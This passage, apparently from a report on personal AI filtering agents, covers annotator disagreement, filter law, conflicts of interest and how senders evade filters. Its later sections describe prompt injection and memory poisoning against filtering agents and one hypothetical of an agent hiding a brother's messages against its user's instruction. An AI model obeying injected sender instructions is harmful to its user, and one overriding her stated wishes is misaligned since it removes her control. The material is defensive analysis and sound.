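These problems matter more because the people in the chain may not all be trying to measure the same thing. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research that points to such disagreement. Three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web pages they judged. For comments labelled toxic in a dataset, more than a third of annotators on average disagreed with the label, even after the researchers had allowed for careless labelling. People in different countries also differ considerably in what they see as harmful.

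Annotators disagree about what counts as harmful partly because some are consistently stricter than others. A model predicts an annotator's labels far better once it adjusts for how strict that person generally is, which wouldn't help if the disagreements were random.

Most datasets use majority vote to settle disagreements between labelers, which makes classifiers look better than they are. A common score for a classifier is the chance that it rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 0.5. On one toxicity task, this score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once researchers properly counted the labels of people who disagreed with the majority.

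A made-up case shows how the choice of judges can decide the result. Suppose 70% of women and 30% of men would call a certain comment hateful, and the filter hides whatever most of its judges call hateful. If women make up a share *w* of the judges, the share who vote to hide the comment is

0.7*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*).

Suppose a panel of three women and nine men gives a comment a harm score of 40%, so the filter shows it. A panel of nine women and three men gives the same comment 60%, so the filter hides it, even though nobody on either panel has made a mistake.

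With jury learning, whoever runs the filter must openly choose whose judgments it follows. The method trains a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment, much as a film recommender predicts how each viewer would rate a new film. The operator then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups. The program repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their votes and combines the results. It can show who dissented and find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. The operator can also vary the jury by subject, with a larger share of religious jurors for comments about religion.

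Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries to judge whether comments were toxic. Compared with the implicit panel in a large toxicity dataset, their juries gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation and non-binary people 31.5 times. The new juries changed the classifier's verdict on 14% of comments, a large effect for a choice that most developers never consciously make. This doesn't mean the new verdicts were better, since the method assumes there is no neutral panel to check them against.

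The jurors are also only predictions of how real annotators would vote. The average error for an individual juror was 0.62 points on the rating scale, much lower than a standard classifier's 1.05 but more than twice the error in predicting the annotators' combined label (0.27). If a dataset contains only a handful of non-binary annotators, the same few people will represent the whole group on every jury.

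The user is the obvious person to decide what her personal agent should treat as harmful, and PRISM's sensitivity profiles are meant to capture her standard directly. But a new user hasn't labelled anything yet, so her agent has to rely on other people's judgement, though jury learning would at least let her choose which people.

### What American law protects

American law leaves the definition of harm largely to those who make and use filters. In 1995 a New York court ruled that by removing some offensive posts, an online service became responsible for the ones it missed. Congress worried that such rulings would discourage companies from building filters for parents, and in 1996 it passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230(c)(2)(B) protects companies that give others "the technical means to restrict access" to material that "the provider or user considers" obscene,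 violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". The word "or" in "provider or user" means a filter's maker can rely on its own view of what is objectionable, even if its customers disagree.

The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009). Zango gave people free videos and games if they installed software that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky's security software treated Zango's programs as adware and blocked them. Zango alleged that Kaspersky's warnings kept coming back after users had chosen to dismiss them permanently, and that people who clicked "Allow" still couldn't install the software. The court held that Section 230 protected Kaspersky whether or not it let users override the block. The judges reasoned that customers unhappy with Kaspersky could uninstall it and buy something less restrictive.

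Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but saw a weakness in that reasoning. He imagined a web browser whose maker secretly removed search results that criticised the company or favoured its competitors. Users who didn't know about the blocking would have no reason to change browsers and wouldn't think to complain to the sites they couldn't find. The same is true of anything a filtering agent removes without telling its user.

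The Ninth Circuit took up Fisher's worry about competitors ten years later, in its ruling in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Both companies sell security software. For eight years neither had flagged the other's products, but in late 2016 Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that users didn't seem to like. It then began blocking Enigma's two best-known products. Enigma said the new definition was a pretext for harming a rival, while Malwarebytes said Enigma's products used deceptive tactics to scare people into downloading them.

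The judges held, two to one, that Section 230 doesn't protect a company that blocks a rival's product to suppress competition. The majority wrote that people who choose security software have to trust it to block what they would want blocked. But they refused to limit "otherwise objectionable" to sexual or violent material, because Congress probably meant the phrase to cover unwanted content that it couldn't foresee. The dissenting judge, Johnnie Rawlinson, replied that the statute makes no exception for competitors and that only Congress could add one.

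Fisher's imaginary browser hid news about a rival agent to keep its own customers, and it also hid newspaper articles criticising its maker. The exception is narrow enough that it would cover the first but perhaps not the second, because a newspaper is not a competitor.

Critics of the *Enigma* ruling think it is already too broad. Goldman, in *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous*, warns that it will expose the makers of protective software to more legal threats and make them hesitate to block dangerous programs. The later history of the case partly supports him. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled that "malicious" and "threat" were factual claims that Enigma could challenge as false, not opinions, according to Winston & Strawn's *Potential Lanham Act Reverberations* (2023). The following June, a trial judge again let Enigma's claims go forward, according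 to Tushnet's *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* (2024). By then Malwarebytes had spent seven years defending itself, and none of these rulings had decided whether its motives were anticompetitive.

Defending such a case may have become even harder. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not a right to avoid being sued, according to MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026). Meta and TikTok therefore couldn't appeal immediately when a lower court ruled against them. They can afford to wait, but a small firm that makes a filtering agent might run out of money before an appeals court hears its defence.

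Neither *Zango* nor *Enigma* involved a language model, but the law's definitions seem broad enough to include one. They cover software that can filter content or "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" it, as an agent does when it writes a morning briefing. The maker must also give multiple users access to a server. Kaspersky qualified because its customers connected to its servers for updates. Bouncer presumably qualifies too, since it classifies posts in Imbue's data centre, but a program that ran entirely on the user's laptop and never contacted its maker might not.

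### Harm as Parliament defines it

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* lists the kinds of legal content that adults must be able to filter on the largest platforms. Section 15, *User empowerment duties*, requires these platforms to offer features that either reduce an adult's chance of encountering such content or alert the adult to it. The definition in Section 16 covers posts that encourage suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, and abuse or incitement to hatred based on race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment.

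The post about churchgoers could therefore count as abuse, and so could the same insult aimed at atheists, because the Act says that "religion" includes a lack of religion. An equally vicious insult to landlords or Conservative voters would not count. A user who wanted protection from political abuse would get little help from these features.

The two sections don't define what makes a post abusive. Under proposals in Ofcom's *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026), each platform would use Ofcom's guidance to decide which posts belong in each of the categories set by Parliament. Adults could choose to avoid a category or receive warnings about it, and could report posts they thought the platform had missed.

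Ofcom proposes to explain the categories as it does in its guidance on content harmful to children. LexBlog's *UK Online Safety Update* (2026) notes that platforms may therefore be able to reuse the systems they built to protect children. That would save them money, but an adult who switched on the filter might get one designed for a 13-year-old. Britain's age checks have already hidden war reporting and a Goya painting from adults for similar reasons. The new features would do less damage, because adults could decline them without proving their age. Platforms would also have to ask registered adults at the earliest opportunity whether they wanted to keep each default setting, which would help because people seldom change defaults on their own.

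In July 2026 Ofcom named eleven platforms that will have these duties. A platform qualifies if it recommends content and has more than 34 million UK users, or more than 7 million if they can also share posts. The final rules should arrive by mid-2027. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* (2026) explains that the duties to give users more control won't apply before then, so there are no error rates yet. The measures that target particular kinds of content wouldn't apply to a platform whose terms already prohibit all such content.

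### Filters whose makers have other interests

Even if a user is happy with her agent's definition of harm, the agent's maker may have reasons to make exceptions. An older example is Adblock Plus, a popular browser extension for blocking advertisements. By default, its Acceptable Ads programme lets through advertisements that meet certain standards for size, placement and labelling. Only large companies pay to take part. Supporters say that modest advertising helps keep websites free, and that companies that pay must still meet the standards. But the maker earns money by letting advertisements reach people who installed the extension to block them.

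Users of Adblock Plus can find the setting and switch it off. A filtering agent could sell exemptions much less visibly. If a shop paid to have its offers treated as important, the user would see one more item in her morning briefing and might never suspect that the shop had paid for it.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect a similar conflict on a much larger scale. They distinguish representatives who act for one side, such as lawyers, from go-betweens who deal with both. Today's platforms are go-betweens that set the terms of an exchange and keep part of its value. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the companies that run these platforms are likely to dominate the market for agents too, because they already have the users and the data, can buy or obstruct new rivals, and need a return on the billions they have invested in AI.

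An agent could also give a platform more influence than a feed does. People can still get their news from several feeds and websites. If a single agent reads everything for them, the platform that owns it controls what reaches them and how the agent describes it, and knows them well enough to tailor both.

Some of this prediction now looks right. Millions of people have set up Muse, and its owner, Meta, makes its money from advertising in the same feeds that a user might want an agent to filter. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their assistants to paying customers, which gives them a stronger reason to please users but doesn't stop them from also taking money from senders later. None of this is evidence that any of the three companies has yet filtered against its users' interests.

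The judges in *Zango* assumed that competition would protect users because customers were free to buy another product. Kapoor and colleagues reply, in effect, that an agent that has learned about its user for years is harder to replace than a security program, because a new agent would start out knowing nothing about her. If so, competition will protect users of filtering agents less well than the judges assumed.

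Kapoor and colleagues want developers to build "agent advocates" instead, which would act only for the user and run on her own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. Building them would require capable models that platforms don't own, public access to computing power, open technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Bouncer partly fits this description, since Imbue doesn't run a social network and hopes to move the filtering onto users' devices. But its model, Gemma, comes from Google, so the filter starts with a large platform company's idea of what "hateful" means.

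### Choosing an independent filter

Middleware, the proposal to let outsiders filter a platform's posts, would let users choose between definitions of harm. A churchgoer could choose a filter run by a religious charity and her neighbour one run by a free speech group, so nobody would need to find a definition of hate that suited them both. Bluesky's labelling services are an existing example.

Critics have several practical objections. A filter has to read posts to judge them, including posts that a user's friends shared only with people they know, and those friends never agreed to let an outside company read them. Each filter company would also have to repeat work that a platform now does once for everybody, such as judging posts in dozens of languages. And if users won't pay for filters, advertisers or campaign groups may, which would bring back the conflict of interest that middleware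 is supposed to remove.

Language models weaken the objection about cost, because one model can apply thousands of different rules without a team of moderators for each. They don't solve the privacy problem unless the model runs on the user's own device. They also don't help a user decide which of twenty filters to trust.

Platforms may resist as well. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, planned a browser extension called Unfollow Everything 2.0, which would let Facebook users clear their news feeds by unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages at once. In May 2024 he asked a court to rule that Section 230 protects such tools, according to the Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms*. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported him, reports that the judge dismissed the case that November because he hadn't built the tool yet. The ruling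 left open whether the law, which protects filter makers from legal claims by senders whose content they block, also protects them from claims by platforms. Zuckerman may file again.

### Filtering people for their own good

An agent with no conflict of interest could still hide things from its user for her own good. Whether that would be paternalistic depends on the definition. *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users* (Donohue, 2023) examines a definition from the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham. They say someone acts paternalistically towards another person if they act regardless of what they think that person wants, and do so only because they expect it to benefit that person. A parent who makes a child wear long trousers on a cold day, whatever the child wants, meets both conditions.

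Rubel and his co-authors apply the definition to Click-Gap, a change Facebook made to its news feed in 2019 to slow the spread of misinformation. Facebook demoted links to websites that received an unusually large share of their clicks from Facebook. The change applied to everyone, including users who would not have wanted it. Rubel and his co-authors consider it paternalistic but justified, because everyone affected could reasonably accept it.

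Donohue denies that Click-Gap was paternalistic and thinks the usual definition of paternalism misses what makes it wrong. Donohue sees nothing wrong with a company caring about its users' well-being, but thinks paternalism is wrong because someone takes over a decision that properly belongs to another person. The main question is then who is entitled to decide. Facebook can argue that the order of its feed is partly its own business, though Donohue thinks users and society also have a claim to some control over it. The maker of a personal agent has a much weaker claim over its user's inbox. If a user says "show me everything from my brother" and the agent hides his messages because they upset her, that is paternalistic under both the usual definition and Donohue's account.

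When a user asks an agent to hide insults, her standing instruction seems to count as consent. But she has consented only to what she could reasonably have expected. "Hide hateful posts" doesn't obviously cover a friend's account of being abused in the street, even if the friend quotes the abuse. Her consent may also become outdated, and it means little if she can't find out what the agent has hidden.

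A defender of more protective agents might answer that an agent can't avoid influencing its user, because it has to put items in some order and leave some out of a briefing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this argument about "nudges", which steer people without removing any of their options. For example, an employer might enrol its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Sunstein argues that every choice is made in a setting that influences it, so objecting to nudges in general is pointless.

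Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that a setting can exist without anyone designing it to steer people, just as many old cities grew without a planner. He also points out that people make many choices in much the same way however the options are worded. He prefers AI systems that ask people questions and help them reach their own judgements, though he accepts that nobody has enough attention to make every choice explicitly.

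Sunstein's premise is hard to deny for a filter, because an agent must put posts in some order. But that doesn't justify choosing the order most likely to calm the user down or change her mind. Where she hasn't said what she wants, the agent can use a simple default that she can see, such as newest first, and ask her only in cases that matter.

Consent is harder to interpret when a user's own wishes conflict. Lazar and colleagues want agents to serve people's considered preferences rather than passing impulses. Suppose a user tells her agent on Sunday to hide all news of her former husband, then asks to see it at one o'clock on Thursday morning. Thursday's request may be an impulse, or she may have written Sunday's instruction in anger and changed her mind after days of thought. If the agent is free to decide which wish is the considered one, it can present any refusal as what she really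 wants.

A user can decide in advance what her agent should hide from her. Someone trying to stop gambling could tell it to hide betting offers and to wait 24 hours before acting on any request to bring them back. The delay would then be her own decision, and she could still change her mind. Gwern's great-aunt made a similar arrangement when she let her daughter screen her calls. Without such advance instructions, the agent should normally do what its user asks now, even if it expects her to regret it. If she wants to open a message that looks like a scam, the agent can first tell her why the message is suspicious.

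## Can senders get past the filter or take it over?

A sender whose message doesn't get through can change it and try again. Spammers have done this for decades, so a filter that did well in last year's tests may do badly now. When the filter is a language model, a sender can also try to control it by putting instructions in the message.

### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game in which both sides weigh gains and losses. For the filter, showing spam does a little harm and hiding a good email does far more. The sender gains when spam arrives, but every change made to disguise it reduces that gain, partly because an advert rewritten too heavily no longer sells anything.

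A filter can succeed without being impossible to fool, as long as the cheapest disguise that would fool it costs the sender more than getting the message through would earn. The sender then has no reason to try.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this with two filters on 2,412 genuine emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. A simulated spammer could change up to 20 words in each email. One filter was a standard program that adds up the evidence from each word. The other was also given the spammer's costs and checked whether an innocent-looking email could be disguised spam.

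| Spammer's tactic | Spam missed by the standard filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the filter that expected disguise |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not tested |
| Adding harmless words | 481 | 93 |
| Swapping words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The standard filter missed every spam email once the spammer added harmless words. A second filter caught nearly as much spam as the standard filter had before the words were added, and hid at most one genuine email. But it was given the exact changes the spammer could make and the effort each took, which the designers of a real filter would have to guess.

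When the spammer and the filter both kept adapting, they never settled on fixed strategies. Words that the spammer added to look innocent became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels.

The history of spam looks similar. In *Combating Spam*, Schneier recalls that when filters blocked known spam sites, spammers disguised where their mail came from. They also broke into innocent people's computers and sent spam from there, partly because people could recognise mail from those they knew. When filters looked for identical bulk messages, spammers made each one different. The security company Kaspersky (2026) reports that spam still made up 45% of the world's email traffic in 2025. That figure counts all mail in circulation, not just what reached people's inboxes.

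Spam survives because it is cheap to send. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The cost would have been much higher without spending on filters. Email has stayed usable only because filter makers keep paying to update their defences.

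### Disguising a message

Instagram banned hashtags that promoted eating disorders in 2012, and users responded by misspelling them. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) traced nearly 700 variants across more than two million posts. The spellings drifted further from the originals over time, and posts with the most altered spellings got more likes. The misspellings did not grow as rapidly on Twitter in the same period, which is good evidence that Instagram's ban caused the growth there.

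People adapt faster when they can see what the filter catches. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected about two million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children. Its filter masks forbidden words in the chat, so users can tell at once when an attempt has failed. The researchers looked closely at 94 users whose messages the filter had masked, and found that these users kept rewording their messages and refining their methods.

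Heavy disguise has a price, because readers have to understand the message too. If *U* is the share of readers who understand a disguised message and *D* is the chance that the filter catches it, the sender does best with the disguise that gives the highest value of

*U*(1 − *D*).

Suppose 90% of readers would understand a lightly disguised post, but the filter catches it 80% of the time. On average, 18% of the audience will see and understand it. With a moderate disguise, 60% would understand the post and the filter catches it 30% of the time, which gives 42%. With a heavy disguise, 20% would understand it and the filter catches it 5% of the time, which gives 19%. The sender will choose the moderate disguise. If the filter then learns to catch moderately disguised posts 80% of the time, the sender can still evade it by switching to the heavy disguise, but the share of the audience reached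 drops from 42% to 19%.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) proposed that formula and tested the trade-off behind it in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They disguised each of 20 false statements about Covid-19 in seven ways at five strengths, then asked seven language models to spot the misinformation. In 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, detection fell significantly as the disguise grew heavier. Simple respellings had little effect. Code words worked much better, and after about two to four of them, depending on the model, each model missed most of the statements.

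Code words also made the statements harder to understand. GPT-4o-mini worked out a single unfamiliar code word only 40% of the time. But no human readers took part, and members of a group that shares a code would presumably do better than a model new to it. A user's own agent could have some advantage over a platform's filter, because the user can tell the agent what her community's words mean.

Senders can also put their message in an image, and MAP-V missed most unwanted posts without access to images. Text-message filters have similar trouble with disguised text. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) describes earlier tests of many kinds of spam detector, including phone apps and commercial services. Senders could manipulate all of them, and detectors also did worse on newer spam.

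Language models have made rewriting very cheap. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, reports on a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, which found that AI now writes over 51% of spam emails. Attackers used models partly to produce several versions of the same message. The study shows that the practice is common, but it doesn't show that it gets spam past filters, because the sample consisted of emails that Barracuda had already detected. Even so, cheaper rewriting lowers *c*, so some disguises that used to cost too much will now be worth trying.

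Language models also help filters. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky after giving them a description of the general ways people encode meaning. The paper concludes that this description is useful for detecting new coded language. Such a description should also go out of date more slowly than a list of current code words.

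### What innocent users lose

Suppose that out of 1,000 posts, ten abusive ones and 40 harmless ones contain a certain word. A filter that hides posts with that word will hide all 50. Once the abusers switch to another word, the rule hides only the 40 harmless posts. If the filter adds a rule for each new word and nobody removes the old ones, it will hide more and more harmless posts.

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, by sending more than 107,000 comments to private test channels. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful comments, and on some datasets it let through up to 94%. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages that had passed, AutoMod removed all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to teach people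 or to support a group. AutoMod evidently relied on particular words, which people sending hateful messages can avoid more easily than people explaining what those words mean.

Some people disguise innocent messages to keep filters from blocking them. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) lists respellings of words for people's identities, such as "leg booty" for LGBT. If a filter learns to treat odd spellings as a sign of evasion, these users will be worse off.

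A language model should handle such cases better than a word list, because it can use the rest of the sentence. But telling it to watch for hidden meanings also makes it more likely to read them into harmless text.

### Text that addresses the filter

Unlike an old spam filter, which counts words, a language model can follow instructions. It receives the user's rule and the sender's message as one stretch of text, so a sender can include instructions meant for the model rather than the reader, a technique called prompt injection. If this works, a filtering agent might show a scam, hide somebody else's message or, if it has access to other software, act on the sender's behalf.

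*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types database commands into a web form, for example. Programmers can prevent this by marking the input as data, which the database will never run as a command. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way. It predicts the next piece of text from everything that came before, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to give priority to its real instructions, or label outside text as data, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever solve prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

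*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a public challenge in which contestants attacked a defended email assistant. An attack counted as a full success only if it got past the defences and made the assistant use a tool with the right content and destination. In the first phase, 0.814% of submissions fully succeeded, and in the second, 0.337% did.

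Even rates this low matter because a sender can try many times. If each attempt has a 0.337% chance and the attempts are independent, a sender has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 205 attempts, and a 97% chance in 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent because people learn from failure, which probably helps the attacker. Getting a filter to show one bad message should also be easier than getting an assistant to complete a whole sequence of actions.

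The software developer Simon Willison (2025) similarly argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough. The standard fix for SQL injection works every time when programmers apply it correctly, he says, and no online database would be safe if it worked only 99% of the time. He is answering people who say that 99% is worth having because no security measure is perfect. His argument is strongest for agents that can spend money or send private data, but 99% is very good if the worst outcome is one more spam message in the feed.

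If an agent has a memory, a sender can influence its later decisions even after the original post is gone. Seo, Choi and colleagues found in *MEMORY Wins All* (2027, released in August 2026 ahead of a conference) that biased social media comments, combined with a tampered add-on that chose what the agent remembered, could sway a personal agent's later answers.

### Limiting what a hijacked filter can do

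Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a sender's instructions, so David C advises designers to limit what can happen if it follows them. He favours ordinary software safeguards that restrict the system's actions, and endorses the principle that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, a stranger who emails you can't read your calendar, so a model shouldn't be able to read it while processing the stranger's email.

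This suggests that a filtering agent should use a judging model with no tools and no memory. The model would receive one message and the user's rules, and return only "show" or "hide" and the number of the rule it applied. An ordinary program would reject any other answer and carry out the decision. A successful injection could then do little more than change the verdict on the sender's own message. The agent should also judge each message separately, because if 30 messages share a prompt, one sender might influence the verdicts on the other 29. Separate judging takes more compute, since the model has to process the rules 30 times.

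A fixed output format doesn't make the verdict correct, and it doesn't suit every task. A morning briefing needs sentences, and a sender's text may influence how the model words them. Assistants such as Duet are even harder to protect, because people want them to read mail and act on it. Requiring approval for payments helps, but the user may be relying on the agent's explanation of why a payment is due.

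Memory needs similar limits. The safest agent would change its stored rules only when the user did something, such as correcting a decision, and not in response to a post's content, though it would learn more slowly. The alternative is to inspect memories for signs of tampering. Seo and colleagues' method found 82.1% of the planted entries and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine ones. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 memories were planted, the method would flag about 82 of them and about 554 genuine ones, so only 13% of the flagged memories would be planted.

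Programs that look for injections in incoming text can also flag harmless text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested seven detectors. One scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall, yet it blocked about a third of the harmless prompts on security-related subjects taken from public collections. For the three detectors the researchers had trained themselves, no cut-off score kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while blocking 10% or less of these prompts. Training on more harmless examples nearly eliminated mistakes on prompts written in the same style as the examples, but many mistakes on the public prompts remained.

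Shire and Kim chose difficult prompts, so these aren't everyday error rates. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports much lower rates on another set of harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. Two of the safety models flagged none of them. The worst, Granite, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. A model that never flagged anything would also get a perfect score on this test, so the results mean little without each model's recall. Such detectors are especially risky for a user who follows computer security, because they could mistake articles about prompt injection for attacks.

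David C is sceptical of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. He warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He sees more value in keeping records of what the system does, because attackers usually have to refine their attacks and the failed attempts may give them away. He says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

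Asking several models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 10% of hostile messages and wrongly hides 2% of wanted ones. The table shows what happens if their errors are independent.

| When the agent hides a message | Hostile messages missed | Wanted messages hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One model says so | 10% | 2% |
| Any of three says so | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| At least two of three say so | 2.8% | 0.1% |

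A majority vote reduces both kinds of error when the models make different mistakes. If all three make exactly the same mistakes, every row of the table is the same as the first, and the user pays for three models but is no better protected than with one. Real models share some of their mistakes, so the benefit of a vote is somewhere in between.

Another defence is to consider who sent the message. On Roblox, a small number of users sent most of the messages the filter masked. Kaushik and colleagues recommend judging conversations as a whole and saving slower, more careful checks for people with a record of violations. An agent could do this for senders it has encountered before, and a sender's record is harder to change than the wording of a message.

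An email sender's reputation is useful only if others can't impersonate that sender. Google began requiring bulk senders to prove their identity in 2024. Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users then fell by 65%, according to the Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail sells email authentication, so it has an interest in publicising the result. Authentication shows where a message came from but not whether it is honest, and a criminal who takes over a friend's account also gets the friend's good reputation. Reputation can also penalise senders who have no record yet, and careful senders who share a service with careless ones, as some Republican campaigns did when they used WinRed.

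### Many filters, few models

A million personal filters may be harder to beat than one platform filter. A spammer who gets past a platform's filter can reach everyone on the platform, but a message that satisfies one user's personal rules may break another's. Senders also get less feedback from personal filters. A Roblox player immediately sees which words the platform masked, while someone who emails a stranger usually can't tell whether an agent hid the message or the stranger ignored it.

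Variety among filters also limits the sender's profit, because a disguise tailored to one person's filter can earn only what that person is worth to the sender. Tailoring is therefore worthwhile only if it is cheap or the target is valuable. This protection was never strong for people with a lot of money to steal, and language models are weakening it by making tailoring cheaper.

The opposing argument is that these million agents run on a few models. A sender who can run the same model can test messages on it without feedback from the recipients. Bouncer's model, Gemma, is free to download. The sender won't know each user's rules, but he can guess the common ones, and a prompt injection may work regardless of the rules.

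Using a different company's model may not help much either. Fillies and colleagues concluded that the type of disguise mattered more than which of the seven models judged it, and Seo and colleagues got similar results from all seven models they tested. But the hate speech tests by Fasching and Lelkes found large differences between models, so one model might let through a borderline insult that another would block. There seems to be no published experiment that tests one sender against many personal filters, which would be the direct way to settle the question.

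On present evidence, personal rules probably make it harder to get one advert or insult past everybody's filter. They give much less protection against an attack on the model itself. Gwern hopes that a model trained on one person would resist such attacks, but his design is untested. One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can fix a weakness for everyone at once. Until a weakness is fixed, an agent's maker could choose at random between two or three models for each message, so that a sender who had tested a message on one model couldn't count on that model filtering it.

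## Do users overrule their filters, and does it work?

Every filter makes mistakes, so its users need ways to overrule it. An override is any act that sets a filter's decision aside, such as opening a hidden item, appealing a block or rewriting a rule. A user who opens everything her agent hides gets no protection from it, but if she never looks, she loses every message it hid by mistake.

Counting overrides doesn't show how well they work. Take again the agent that rightly hides 45 items in a day and wrongly hides 19.

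| What the user opens | Wanted items recovered (of 19) | Unwanted items seen (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of hidden items, at random | 16 | 38 |
| 1% of hidden items, at random | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 80% of the wanted items and 10% of the unwanted ones | 15 | 4 or 5 |

The user in the bottom row opens about 31% of the hidden items and recovers nearly as many wanted items as the user who opens 85%. She can do that only if the agent gives her enough information to guess which items it wrongly hid.

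### People who open the cover

Instagram blurs some graphic images and puts a warning over them, partly so that people with mental health problems can avoid them. Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi (2022), in *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, tested whether this works. In one study they asked people whether they wanted to uncover a blurred image, and in another they let people uncover it. Between 80% and 85% wanted to look or did look. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely to leave the image covered.

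Some participants may have looked once just to find out what such covers hide. *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024) tested this by scattering a series of covered images among neutral and pleasant ones. Most people uncovered the first covered image, and many kept going. Vulnerable people again behaved much like everyone else. The covers also seem to do little for those who look. *A nervous wait* (Takarangi, Bridgland and Simister, 2023) found that the covers made people anxious beforehand without softening their reaction to the image.

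People in an experiment are probably more willing to look at hidden content because they know the researchers have something to show them. Nextdoor users, who were reading their ordinary feeds, almost never switched hidden comments back on. A switch is also easier to ignore than a blurred picture in the middle of the screen. An agent's users could plausibly behave either way, depending on how the agent displays what it hides.

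Users may open hidden content because they doubt the filter, as well as out of temptation. For *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 disabled social media users about filters for ableist comments, which insult or belittle people because of a disability. Most said they would find a "view original comment" button too tempting, and one guessed she would press it 80% of the time. But another said a label that named the kind of abuse would make her less likely to look. If the label said only "ableism", she said, she might open the comment to check whether the filter had got it right.

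### What browser warnings show

Browsers provide a much larger record of whether people heed warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table gives the share that people clicked past. The Firefox figure for site identity comes from users of a test version.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
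|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be trying to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Warnings about harmful software and stolen passwords were almost never wrong, and most people obeyed them. People ignored identity warnings more often, which was partly sensible because these were often false alarms, caused by honest site owners setting up their security certificates badly. But false alarms also teach people to ignore real warnings. If most of what an agent covers turns out to be harmless, its user will probably get into the habit of opening everything, including scams.

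Chrome users clicked past identity warnings about twice as often as Firefox users. One likely reason is that Firefox, by default, saved a user's choice to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose a person turns back from one suspicious site and visits a second site nine times, accepting it whenever a warning appears. Firefox shows two warnings, for a click-through rate of 50%. Chrome shows ten, for a rate of 90%, although the person behaved the same way in both browsers.

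People may also pay less attention to warnings they see often. Chrome users clicked past the most common identity error 82% of the time, compared with 57% for the less common expired-certificate error, and they did so faster. Nearly half of those who continued past an identity warning of any kind decided within 1.5 seconds.

Requiring more clicks did not deter people from dismissing warnings. Chrome's warning about harmful software took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed theirs more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as they need to. A warning's appearance may matter more than the number of clicks. In a later study by Google and University of Pennsylvania researchers, few people read or understood the advice in a warning, but graphics promoting the safest choice could guide them to it (Lemos, 2015, *Google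 Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*).

The browser study also gives a reason to discount very high figures from experiments. Earlier laboratory tests of a similar Firefox warning found click-through rates of 55% to 80%, but in one of them, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

### People who stop looking

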